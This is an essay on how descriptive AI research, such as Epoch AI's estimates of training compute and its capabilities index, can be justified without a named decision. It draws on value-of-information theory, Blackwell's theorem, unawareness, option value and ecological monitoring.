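# Descriptive research on AI capabilities and inputs: what justifies it when no decision is in view

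## What descriptive AI research is, and why it is asked to name a decision

Descriptive research on artificial intelligence records and summarises facts such as how much computing power developers put into a model, how the model scores on tests, what it costs and who uses it. It does not test what caused those facts or recommend an action. Universities, companies and nonprofits do this research. One nonprofit, Epoch AI, focuses on it and keeps databases on models, chips, data centres and test scores.

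Descriptive AI research mainly studies inputs and capabilities. Inputs are the computing power, data, algorithms, money, energy and people that go into making AI systems. Capabilities are what the systems can do, which researchers usually measure by tests or by the tasks a system completes. Epoch AI's mission page, *Making sense of AI*, makes roughly the same split, calling the two "drivers" and "progress", and adds a heading for effects on the economy and the wider world.

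The standard example of an input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* reports that, as of November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (roughly, the most advanced at any given time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

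Developers seldom publish a model's training compute directly, so others have to estimate it. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI blog post, does this in two ways for the image-recognition network AlexNet. AlexNet's designers had reported that training took two graphics chips five to six days. Each chip could do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that it ran at a third of that speed. Multiplying chips, speed and seconds gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI then counted the operations in the network, multiplied by the number of images it processed in training, and got a result within 10% of the first.

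Estimates for newer models are rougher. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a 2024 podcast episode, Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, described how Epoch estimated the compute used to train Gemini Ultra. Google had not released the training details, so Epoch guessed the number of chips and the length of training, and separately inferred the scale from the model's test scores. The two results roughly agreed, and Epoch settled on 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which Sevilla said could be off by a factor of five. This kind of description involves a good deal of inference, even though it describes a fact about the past.

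The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an example of descriptive research on capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and once the best models solve nearly all of them, their scores no longer distinguish the models. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number per model. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year. A point on this scale means little by itself, so Epoch also publishes curves that convert an ECI value into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

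Descriptive research is distinct from closely related work such as forecasting. For example, a claim that the growth of training compute will last until 2030 is a forecast. The record of past growth alone does not justify it because, as OpenAI's post warned, past trends are not enough to predict how long the growth would continue.

A claim about why the growth happened is a causal explanation. Sevilla told Filan that better hardware accounted for only about a fifth of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and that higher spending accounted for most of the rest. Those figures divide up the growth without explaining why companies raised their spending so smoothly. Sevilla offered only guesses about that, such as that companies wanted to learn to handle large training runs step by step before risking a very expensive one.

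Policy analysis weighs what to do. Sevilla's organisational statement for Epoch AI, *What is Epoch?* (2025), illustrates how descriptive research differs. Epoch might publish an estimate of how many developers a rule on compute would cover, but it would not officially recommend the rule.

Documents often combine description with other kinds of work. OpenAI's post counted operations but also urged early work on safety and on malicious use, and a later addendum suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research. So "descriptive" applies to a piece of work, or part of one, and seldom to everything an organisation does.

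### From a blog post to an organisation

Most accounts of this work begin with OpenAI's 2018 post, which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI said it chose compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", while progress in algorithms and data is hard to track. In the same month, AI Impacts recorded the figure on a reference page, *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and noted that nobody there had verified the calculations.

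Sevilla began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised to find no systematic record of trends in the field. "If nobody's doing it, then I better get to it," he recalled in Henshall's *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (2024). He and Pablo Villalobos spent their spare hours going through papers and noting what had gone into each model.

They started with parameter counts, the number of adjustable values inside a model. In the first call for volunteers, who were to give an hour a week, Sevilla described this as "hardly the most important metric", though an important one and particularly easy to estimate. One reader objected that the counts are misleading because some new models use only a small part of their parameters on any given input, and suggested plotting compute. By mid-2021 the dataset described in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine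 Learning* held 139 systems going back to 1952, and Sevilla was recruiting again, this time for weekly meetings and assigned reading. The motive throughout was to fill a gap in the record, and nobody in these early posts mentions anyone waiting to use the numbers in a decision.

The compute figures followed in early 2022. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled data on 123 systems, compared with the 15 behind OpenAI's estimate. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They treated very large models, starting in late 2015, as a separate group whose training compute doubled about every 10 months, though they were not confident that the group was distinct.

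Correcting the doubling time from 3.4 months to 6 lowers the implied growth in compute over five years from a factor of about 200,000 to about 1,000. Sevilla and colleagues note that Lohn and Musser had used the 3.4-month figure to project future training costs and had concluded that the growth was unsustainable. Sevilla and colleagues stated only general hopes for their own paper, which were that it would help others see how much of recent progress came from scale and that it would improve forecasts.

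The paper did well enough online that the group looked for funding and founded Epoch AI in April 2022. By the end of that year, Epoch had a staff of 13 and $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder. In its founding announcement, Epoch said its mission was to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. It named grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers as the people whose decisions this would inform. The plan was half trend analysis and half forecasting models.

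Epoch has since widened its mission, and now aims to improve society's understanding of the drivers, progress and impact of AI, without favouring any agenda. This probably makes the work useful to more people, but it also makes it harder to say what the work is for. People who ask when transformative AI will arrive usually have plans that depend on the date, but the broader mission doesn't specify whose plans depend on the research.

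Comparable groups include Stanford's AI Index, which compiles data on AI every year, and Our World in Data, which curates data on world trends of all kinds. AI Impacts, another such group, relies more on surveys and on analogies with other technologies. METR measures the time horizon of models, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

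### Filan's question

Late in the 2024 interview, Filan told Sevilla that one way to think about information is that its point is to change decisions, and that a fact matters more when it changes a more important decision. He then asked whether Sevilla knew "what decisions people might be making differently" because of Epoch's work.

Filan was asking about decision relevance, the degree to which a finding could change what someone chooses to do. He presented the premise as a view that someone could hold, and it has a formal counterpart in decision theory's value-of-information calculation. It also matters in practice, because a donor who pays for a database could have paid for something else. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026).

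It is easy to find results that lead readers to ask what decision they inform. In December 2026, Epoch AI's list of recent publications, *Our latest work*, included the finding that US adults correctly spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time, close to chance, down from about 71% for early models from the image generator Midjourney. The finding is rather striking, but it is less clear who would act differently at 54% than at 71%.

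Sevilla, the head of Epoch, named only one kind of decision, policymaking, and above all rules that take effect above a set amount of training compute. He had only "a big suspicion" that US officials had looked at Epoch's data when they chose their threshold. More generally, he hoped that people who plan for AI would rely on "facts rather than vibes". His uncertainty about the threshold doesn't prove the work useless, since officials rarely publish where a number came from, but it does mean that the case for the work could not rest on that example alone.

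A year later, in the 2025 statement for Epoch AI, he made the general claim more firmly, writing that if everyone collectively knows more about AI, "we will make better decisions on average". He added that he would not agree with every decision the work informs. Stanford HAI makes a similar claim for the 2026 edition of its AI Index, which is meant to give policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the public the evidence to make informed decisions.

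The claim is plausible, but it assumes that the findings reach people who did not already have them, that these readers understand the numbers correctly, and that some of them choose differently as a result. On the first point, Sevilla argues that a few insiders at AI companies hold most of the information by default, while everybody else sees it late and in part. That is a good reason to publish, but it also implies that the gain falls mostly to outsiders, and he conceded to Filan that companies already know much of what Epoch works out.

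The words "on average" matter most in this claim. The average has to account for the stakes of decisions as well as their number, because ten slightly better purchasing decisions do not make up for one much worse decision about national security. A decision can also be better for the person who makes it and worse for others. The same chart of compute growth can help a regulator prepare and help a company decide to race, and Sevilla accepts that Epoch has no control over which of these happens. The claim holds only if the people who use the data have aims that are compatible enough, or good enough, that pursuing them with better information leaves everyone better off overall. That makes it partly a claim about society, which careful work on the data cannot establish.

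The claim also doesn't help in choosing between projects, because any true and readable fact about AI would satisfy it. Epoch is more selective in practice. When it considers a paying partner, it asks, among other things, whether the partner will be making important decisions about AI.

### Three meanings of "unclear"

When researchers say that the decision relevance of their work is unclear, they may mean any of three things.

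The decision may not exist yet. Sevilla and Villalobos began their spreadsheet before the surge of government interest in regulating AI, when they could not have identified an official who needed the data. It is unreasonable to blame a researcher for failing to name a choice that nobody faces. But this defence could be offered for a record of anything, so the researcher also needs some reason to expect that choices of a certain kind will come up, and some reason to start recording now instead of reconstructing the figures later.

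In other cases a decision exists but the researcher does not know about it. In Epoch AI's survey of users for 2025, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center said that a report on Germany's AI compute strategy had relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters and had fed into conversations with senior German policymakers. The people who compiled the database may not have had Germany in mind. Asking readers can help researchers find out about such uses. The answers need some discounting, because Epoch AI asked people who benefit from its work and published only a selection of their responses.

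In other cases the decision is well known, but nobody knows whether the finding would change it. In the same survey, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Coefficient Giving wrote that AI timelines, meaning when advanced AI will arrive, are a key crux for its AI grantmaking. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. He added that Epoch's reports were a frequent source of values for the timelines analysis. His response shows who makes the decision, what the decision is and how the data reaches it, but not whether any grant would have gone elsewhere if compute had grown threefold a year instead of fivefold. Finding out would require rerunning the analysis with the lower number and seeing whether the grants changed.

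These situations call for different evidence: a forecast of what choices are coming, a survey of who uses the data, or a test of how sensitive a known choice is to the number. They can feel identical to the researcher, who has no answer to Filan's question in any of them. The researcher also has no answer when the finding will never matter to any decision, so failing to name one is weak evidence about whether the finding will matter.

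## How information gets its value from decisions

Decision theory formalizes Filan's premise that the point of information is to change decisions. It defines the value of information as the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) set out the calculation for statisticians who advise businesses. Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966) became a standard reference for it in decision analysis.

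To illustrate the calculation with an invented case, a regulator must choose between a light rule and a strict rule for AI companies, and thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast. The costs, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| Rule | Cost if progress is slow | Cost if progress is fast | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Strict | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With no further information, the regulator picks the strict rule, at a cost of 20. If she could find out for certain how fast progress will be, she would switch to the light rule in the 70% of cases where progress is slow, and save 20. In the other 30% she would keep the strict rule and save nothing. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.7 × 20 = 14.

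Raiffa and Schlaifer give the general version, for any number of acts and states of the world:

value of perfect information = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Here u(a, s) is the utility of act a in state s, E is the probability-weighted average over states, and maxₐ means taking the best act. The two terms differ only in whether the chooser picks an act after seeing the state, as in the first, or before seeing it, as in the second. With costs counted as negative utilities, the difference for the regulator is −6 − (−20) = 14. No study of the question could be worth more than this to her. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend calculating this upper limit early, because it requires only the beliefs the chooser already has.

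Real studies are sometimes wrong. To value one, the chooser works out the best act after each possible result z, and averages over the results:

value of a study = Σ P(z) · maxₐ E[u(a, s) | z] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether progress is fast or slow. It has a 62% chance of returning a "slow" result, which would lower the probability of fast progress to about 10%. The light rule would then have an expected cost of about 10, compared with 20 for the strict rule, so the regulator would switch to it. After a "fast" result, she would stay with the strict rule. With the study, her expected cost is 0.38 × 20 + 0.06 × 100 = 13.6, where 0.06 is the chance that progress is fast and the study misses it. The study is therefore worth 20 − 13.6 = 6.4.

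Now suppose the regulator's prior probability of fast progress is 60% and the study is right 65% of the time. A "slow" result lowers that probability to 45%, and a "fast" result raises it to 74%. The strict rule has the lower expected loss in both cases, so she chooses it whatever the result. She learns something about AI progress, but the study is worth nothing here because it doesn't change her choice.

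The two rules do equally well when the chance of fast progress is 20%, so a study has value only if some result would move the regulator's estimate across 20%. If she starts at 60%, the study would need to be right about 86% of the time. A study that is right 80% of the time is therefore worth nothing to her, though it is worth 6.4 to a regulator who starts at 30%. The value of a finding depends on what people already believe, even when they face identical choices.

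The values of separate studies also don't simply add up. Suppose the regulator who puts the chance of fast progress at 60% gets two studies, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both results are "slow", that chance drops to about 9% and she switches to the light rule. Having both studies lowers her expected cost from 20 to 16.8, although either study alone would have been worthless to her. If she starts at 30% instead, the first study is worth 6.4 and the second adds only 1.6. I think this is a problem for asking Filan's question of one chart at a time.

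Findings that are not worth having individually can be worth having together. A fifth tracker of the same quantity can add almost no value, even if the first was valuable.

### Free information and the ideal reasoner

The value did not fall below zero in any of these cases. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that it never does for a single ideal reasoner if the information is free. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Torsell traces the argument back through Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

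Good's proof starts from a set of acts, a set of hypotheses and an experiment with several possible outcomes. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the experiment has outcome k:

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Here uᵢⱼ is the utility of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. Someone who acts without looking at the outcome has to use one act throughout, so she can get at most maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each outcome and get Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The second sum is at least as large as the first, because she could still use the same act for every outcome. The two are equal only when one act is among the best after every outcome, as the strict rule was for the regulator who started at 60%.

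Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse. If a probability based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence, why is it better to bet on a probability based on more evidence? Good's theorem explains why a reasoner should make a free observation. He extended it to evidence she already has by treating that evidence as a record. Consulting the record is itself an observation, so she should keep consulting it as long as doing so is practically free.

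The same reasoning applies to a free public database. An ideal reader has no reason not to read it, but that doesn't justify paying to compile it, because under the theorem the gain from reading it can be zero.

The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The reasoner has a probability for every hypothesis and a utility for every result, and she maximises expected utility. She updates by conditionalisation: after seeing an outcome, she adopts the probabilities she had previously assigned conditional on that outcome. Looking doesn't itself reduce her utility, leaves the same acts open to her, and doesn't affect the events that determine whether those acts succeed.

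Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without such restrictions. Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian reply, that the information in supposed exceptions isn't free because learning it has a hidden downside. Learning the ending of a detective novel, for example, spoils the suspense. That reply protects the theorem but narrows the range of real cases in which information counts as free.

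For AI data, the assumption about updating is probably the one that fails most often. Suppose the regulator, who starts out thinking fast progress is 60% likely, believes her study is right 95% of the time when it is right only 65% of the time. After a "slow" result, she puts the chance of fast progress at 7%, when it is really 45%, and adopts the light rule. Across both possible results, her expected loss is 31.6, compared with 20 without the study.

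The regulator loses because she misjudges how reliable the study is. An estimate's error range is therefore part of what makes it useful. The wide margin Sevilla gave for Gemini Ultra's training compute makes the estimate look less impressive, but it makes a mistake like hers less likely.

Hosiasson's paper helps assess Sevilla's claim that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. She gave two arguments about a person who places a series of bets. In the first, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and showed that more evidence does not lower the bettor's actual winnings. In the second, she dropped that assumption and showed only that more evidence does not lower the winnings the bettor expects. Sevilla's claim is about how decisions actually turn out, so it needs something like the first argument, which assumes that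 readers' beliefs are accurate as well as consistent.

Good's theorem is about a single decision-maker. When several people see the same information and react to one another, all of them can end up worse off than they would have been without it.

### Decisions that nobody has named

The formula requires a decision, but not one that is certain to arise. If decision d has probability q_d of arising, and a study would be worth v_d if it did, the study's expected value is the sum of q_d × v_d over all the decisions it might inform.

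Suppose there are ten possible decisions, each with a 5% chance of arising, and the study would yield a gain of 6.4 in each one that arises. Its expected gain is 10 × 0.05 × 6.4 = 3.2, so it is worth doing at any cost up to 3.2, even though no single decision would justify spending more than 0.32. Adding the gains is valid only if the gain from one decision doesn't depend on what people choose in another.

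If the ten decisions arise independently, there is a 60% chance that none of them will arise, so a study that was well worth doing will more often than not inform no decision. Finding no use for one dataset is therefore only weak evidence that compiling it was a mistake. Finding no use for any of ten such datasets would be strong evidence, because the chance of that would be below 1%.

The 5% is hard to estimate. The best way is probably to count how many of the similar datasets that researchers began ten years ago later informed a decision of the relevant kind. The count has to include forgotten datasets, since people tend to remember the ones that were used. Legislative calendars can help too, because some laws have review dates and some agencies have to revise their thresholds. Forecasters can also estimate the chance that a legislature will pass a rule based on training compute. Asking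 potential users is easier but less reliable, because few people will turn down free data.

These numbers are easy to inflate, and the person supplying them often wants the study to go ahead. Hardly anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance here, but using the higher figure doubles the justified budget. An advocate can also lengthen the list of decisions by splitting one into several. A rule on training compute could be listed as separate decisions about the threshold, reporting and enforcement, even if the same officials settle all three at one meeting.

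The gains are just as easy to exaggerate. The figure of 6.4 applies to a regulator who starts at 30%. If five of the ten decision makers start at 60%, the sum falls from 3.2 to 1.6. If the other five already have a comparable study, each of them gains 1.6 instead of 6.4, and the sum falls to 0.4. It falls further if someone could do the study just as well after the decision arises.

High stakes make the problem worse. If better data would improve a single decision by $100 million, and that decision had a 5% chance of arising, the data would be worth an expected $5 million, as much as Epoch spent in 2025. It is easy to imagine a decision like that in AI policy, for Epoch's data or for almost any other AI research project.

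The sum would be more informative if an analyst wrote down the decisions and their probabilities before collecting any data, and stated for each decision what finding would change the choice. Someone without a stake in the project could then apply the same method to a rival project. If both projects score very highly, the method probably overestimates value.

### Comparing sources for every decision at once

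Some sources of information can be compared without specifying the decisions they will be used for. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, describes a source by the probability of each observation in each state of the world. He calls one source more informative than another if, for any set of available acts and any losses they might lead to, a person with the first source can achieve every pattern of expected losses across states that a person with the second can.

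He defines a second relation without reference to acts or losses. One source is sufficient for another if there is a procedure, possibly a random one, that turns observations from the first into observations with the same probabilities as those from the second. The procedure has to work in every state and can't depend on which state is true. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls the second source a "garbling" of the first. Garbling includes adding noise and throwing away detail.

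By Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. In 1951, Blackwell proved that a source is at least as good for every decision as any garbling of it, but he proved the converse only for two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with the full result for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extends it to experiments with infinitely many.

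One direction is easy to see. A person with the better source can garble it and then do whatever a person with the worse source would do, so she can always match that person's results. For instance, someone with the study that is right 80% of the time can reverse its answer at random one time in four, which gives her an answer that is right 65% of the time. The 80% study is therefore at least as good as the 65% study for every decision that depends on whether progress is fast or slow. The other direction, which is harder to prove, is that if no such garbling exists, the supposedly worse source does better for at least one decision.

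A trend line is calculated from a dataset and discards the individual points, so the full dataset is at least as useful as the line for every decision, including decisions nobody has thought of yet. A reader who had only OpenAI's doubling time couldn't check how much it depended on the few systems behind it. The full table that Sevilla and colleagues assembled lets readers fit the line again, leave out doubtful entries, or test whether the largest models form a separate group. Likewise, the benchmark scores used to compute the ECI are at least as useful as the index itself.

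Blackwell proved that this ranking still holds when the user combines each source with the same independent source, so a publisher doesn't need to know everything else that readers have. The theorem also extends beyond people who maximise expected utility. *Blackwell’s Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (Li and Zhou, 2015) proves the equivalence for people who are averse to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, assuming, among other things, that they can commit in advance to a plan for each possible result.

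But the theorem doesn't justify the cost of making a dataset, because the dataset's value would be at least as high as the line's even if both were worth nothing. The theorem also doesn't account for the effort of using the data, and a minister with only five minutes may get more from the line. And it applies only if the line comes from the dataset alone. If an analyst used private knowledge to correct some of the figures before fitting the line, the line contains information that the published dataset lacks.

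Most pairs of sources can't be ranked in this way, and a compute series and a set of test scores generally can't be either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training compute always grows quickly when AI progress is fast, but also grows quickly in 40% of the cases where progress is slow, because companies are spending heavily for little gain. Suppose also that models pass a hard set of tests 60% of the time when progress is fast and never when it is slow.

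For the original regulator, who starts at 30%, the compute series is worth 8.4 and the test scores are worth 4.4. A second regulator has the same beliefs but would lose only 30 under the light rule if progress were fast. She initially favours the light rule, and rapid growth in compute wouldn't change her mind, so the compute series is worth nothing to her. A passed test would change her mind, so the test scores are worth 1.8 to her.

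In this example, slow growth in compute rules out fast progress, while a passed test confirms it. Which source is better depends on which mistake is worse. A funder choosing between a compute database and a set of tests therefore has to think about the decisions the data would inform. Blackwell's theorem gives a good reason to publish the full record of whatever one measures, but it seldom helps one choose what to measure.

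### Acts and states missing from the list

All of these calculations start from a list. Raiffa and Schlaifer's starts with the acts the chooser wants to compare and the states she believes possible. They admit that she must draw up the list of acts by a "purely intuitive selection" before any formal analysis can start. Blackwell's theorem doesn't need a list of acts, but it still needs the states, because he describes each source by what one would observe in each state.

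In practice, listing the options can be harder than choosing among them. A graduate student in operations research, commenting on *Value of Information: Four Examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that this is probably true of choosing a career, which makes it more of a search problem. The same could be true of AI policy, where some of the options and dangers are new.

A regulator who has never thought of fast AI progress as a possibility adopts the light rule, which costs nothing if progress is slow, the only case she has in mind. She would think a study of AI progress worthless, because she sees nothing to find out. If the chance of fast progress is in fact 30%, her true expected cost is 30. Learning that fast progress is possible, and how likely it is, would move her to the strict rule and lower her expected cost by 10. Perfect information would then lower it by another 14.

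Economists call her condition unawareness. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) measures the gain from ending it. In his simplest example, a person chooses a pair of incomes, one for each of two equally likely states. She can get at most y* in one state, if she gives up all income in the other. She can guarantee herself at most ȳ whichever state occurs.

If she is aware of only one state, she arranges to receive y* in that state and nothing in the other, which gives her y*/2 on average. If she is aware of both states but doesn't know which will occur, her best choice gives her ȳ. If she knows which will occur, she gets y*. The value of awareness is therefore ȳ − y*/2, and the value of information is y* − ȳ. They add up to y*/2 whatever ȳ is, so the more she gains from awareness, the less she can gain from information. Quiggin (2016), the published version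 under the same title, extends the result to a general class of choice sets, apart from effects of scale.

How the total value divides between awareness and perfect information depends on how much a person loses by preparing for both states. Suppose the regulator also has a compromise rule, with a loss of 5 if progress is slow and 25 if it is fast, for an expected loss of 11. Once she is aware that progress could be fast, she will choose the compromise. Awareness is then worth 19 and perfect information adds only 5, for the same total of 24.

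So descriptive research may be worth more than the standard calculation implies. OpenAI's 2018 post gave a doubling time that later work revised substantially, which limited its value as a measurement. If the post also led some readers to consider for the first time that compute might keep growing very quickly, that could have mattered more than the exact rate, at least for readers who could easily prepare.

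Quiggin's work only partly repairs the standard theory, because calculating the value of awareness requires knowing the full list of states and their probabilities. An analyst can make this calculation for somebody else or in hindsight, but the unaware regulator can't make it for herself, and a funder can't make it for possibilities that nobody has imagined.

The answer also depends on how one models unawareness. Quiggin considers a different kind of unaware person, who doesn't distinguish the two states and therefore considers only options that have the same payoff in both. In his symmetric example, she picks ȳ, as a fully aware person without information would, so awareness is worth nothing.

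Other work on unawareness weakens the case for information. Galanis's *The value of information under unawareness* shows that information can have negative value even for a single person whose beliefs are correct about everything he is aware of. Good's guarantee no longer holds because what the person is aware of varies, and he misreads what this variation reveals. Madotto's doctoral thesis at Bocconi University finds that people who know they may be overlooking some outcomes have less to gain from information.

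In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø develop a theory of choice for people who know that their list of possibilities is incomplete. A regulator may be able to use such a theory to decide how to allow for surprises. But to value a particular dataset, she would still have to judge how likely it is to reveal a possibility missing from her list, and how much that possibility would matter.

A calculated value of zero means that no result would change the choice among the listed acts and states. A researcher can fairly reply that the finding might add to the list, but that reply is convincing only if there is some evidence that records of this kind have led people to consider possibilities they had missed.

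## Collecting a record before its use is known

A baseline is a record of conditions before a change, which people can later use to measure the change. The objection that a study can wait until a decision arises holds for most research, but it is weakest for baselines, because people have to collect them before the change. A school that wonders in 2027 whether chatbots have changed how its pupils write needs essays from before chatbots arrived, and if it kept none, it can't commission them then.

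Economists describe the advantage of acting early as option value, the value of keeping a later choice open or better informed before anyone knows whether it will arise. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) developed the idea for projects that permanently destroy something.

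Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16 if left alone. The valley is worth 8 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. But if she will learn the valley's true worth next year, she can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 16 and build the dam if it is worth 0. This gives her 13 on average, ignoring the year's delay. The extra 3 is the value of next year's information, which she can use only if she hasn't already flooded the valley.

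Letting a year go unrecorded is a bit like flooding the valley, since nobody can go back and record it. But the money spent on recording can't be recovered either. Option value is therefore a reason to weigh the loss of a later choice against the cost of keeping the record, not a reason to record everything.

### When an early start pays

In another invented case, a data series costs 1 a year for five years. A decision may then arise that yields 40 with the series and 10 without it. The series adds 30 if the decision arises and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is 30p, where p is the probability that the decision arises. That exceeds the total cost of 5 only if p is above one-sixth.

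This assumes that nobody can recover the series later. Researchers can often rebuild part of it from documents, archives or people's memories, and they need to do so only if the decision arises. If rebuilding recovers a share r of the extra 30 at a cost of c, the early start is worth 30(1 − r) + c more than rebuilding, and p has to exceed 5 divided by that amount.

| Share of the extra 30 that rebuilding recovers | Cost of rebuilding | Advantage of starting early, if the decision arises | Probability needed |
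|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 17% |
| Half | 3 | 18 | 28% |
| Four-fifths | 2 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Nine-tenths | 1 | 4 | Never pays |

In the last row, starting early is a mistake even if the decision is certain to come.

Starting a record is easier to justify if the researchers can stop early. Suppose they learn after two years whether the decision will arise, and stop if it won't. They then spend 2 for certain and the other 3 only with probability p, so starting is worthwhile if 30p is more than 2 + 3p, which requires p to be above about 7%.

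A researcher who can't name a decision can't say much about whether anyone will want the record (p), but she can often say a good deal about whether someone could rebuild it later (r). That depends on archives and sampling, and she may know more about it than anyone else. If she says the material will be gone by next year, a funder can check. Her claim doesn't establish that anyone will want the record, but if true, it removes the best reason for waiting.

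### The dispute over monitoring in ecology

Ecologists have modelled this problem directly because conservation agencies run many surveys that count birds, trees or bats without tying the counts to any action. Nichols and Williams (2006), in *Monitoring for conservation*, call this surveillance monitoring and think much of it is inefficient. They prefer targeted monitoring, in which managers write down competing hypotheses about how a population will respond to their actions, then collect data to distinguish between them.

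Their main example is the programme that sets hunting rules for mallard ducks in North America. The managers want a large harvest over the long run, but they value harvests less when they predict a population below 8.8 million breeding birds. They began in 1995 with four models of the population, which combined two hypotheses about how much hunting reduces survival with two about how much crowding reduces breeding. Each model started with a weight of 25%. An aerial survey estimates the number of ducks each year, and the models that predicted it well gain weight. The managers then use the estimate and the weights to choose among four packages of bag limits and season lengths.

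Nichols and Williams accept that surveillance produces useful information, but they doubt that it produces the most useful information for the money. An agency that waits for a statistically significant decline before it acts may lose several years, and it then has to pay for a second study to find a remedy. They also suspect that some surveys are set up because asking for more "baseline" data is easier than working out hypotheses, and they warn that a survey can become a deliberate delaying tactic. Somebody who doesn't want AI regulation could likewise call for better data in order to delay it.

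Nichols and Williams offer an argument rather than a formal model, and it works best when managers already know their objective, possible actions and some plausible hypotheses. They allow that a baseline survey might be justified where there has been too little study to suggest hypotheses, although they would consider targeted monitoring even there. Their advice is mainly for new programmes, and they don't propose abolishing all the existing ones.

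Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, ask what happens when the hypotheses leave out something important. In their model, a manager splits a budget between a targeted programme (1) and a surveillance programme (2). Each programme has a chance q of delivering a known management benefit R, and a chance p of detecting an unforeseen threat if one emerges. A threat emerges with probability f, and it costs C if neither programme detects it. The expected net benefit is:

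V = R[1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)] − fC(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The bracket after R is the chance that at least one programme delivers the known benefit, and the product of the last two factors is the chance that both miss the threat. Wintle and colleagues assume that more money never makes a programme worse, that targeted monitoring is at least as good as the other programme at delivering the known benefit, and that detecting a threat averts its whole cost. The formula also treats the two programmes' successes as independent.

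If the manager has to put the whole budget into one programme, surveillance is better when:

p₂ − p₁ > (R / fC)(q₁ − q₂)

Suppose targeted monitoring is 60 percentage points more likely to deliver the known benefit, and that benefit is half as large as the expected loss from unforeseen threats. To be worth choosing instead, surveillance must be at least 30 points more likely to detect a threat. If surveillance has no advantage in detecting threats, it is the worse choice however large the threats are.

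Researchers disagree about whether surveillance monitoring is better at detecting surprises. Nichols and Williams point out that the duck survey, which exists to set hunting rules, also detected an unexpected decline in pintail ducks. Wintle and colleagues themselves give another example that counts against the claimed advantage. Gene Likens and his colleagues were studying how forest cutting and herbicides affected nutrients at Hubbard Brook, and their data later helped link sulphur dioxide emissions to acid rain. But a surveillance programme usually covers more species, places and variables, so it has more chances to detect something unexpected.

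Wintle and colleagues also give an example in which the manager can split her budget between the two programmes. She looks after about 200 colonies of a threatened insect and has $100,000 for monitoring. Success would add 10 colonies, while an unforeseen disaster, with a probability of 1%, would destroy 100. Targeted monitoring alone yields an average of 7.0 added colonies, and surveillance alone yields 2.05. She does best by spending 57% of the money on targeted monitoring and the rest on surveillance. If her total budget were below about $70,000, she should spend it all on targeted monitoring.

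Surveillance probably deserves its share of the budget mostly because it is a second attempt at the known problem, rather than because it might detect an unknown one. It has at most a 5% chance of detecting the disaster, so detection is worth no more than 0.01 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.05 of a colony. It also has up to a 30% chance of delivering the known benefit, which matters in the 20% of cases where a well-funded targeted programme fails. This could be worth as much as 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6 of a colony. The case for watching for surprises would be stronger if the disaster were likelier or easier to detect.

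Wintle and colleagues suggest estimating f from how often costly surprises have happened, which they think people could do to within a factor of ten. The chance of detection is harder to estimate. They looked for a surveillance programme whose founders had set out this reasoning before starting, and found none.

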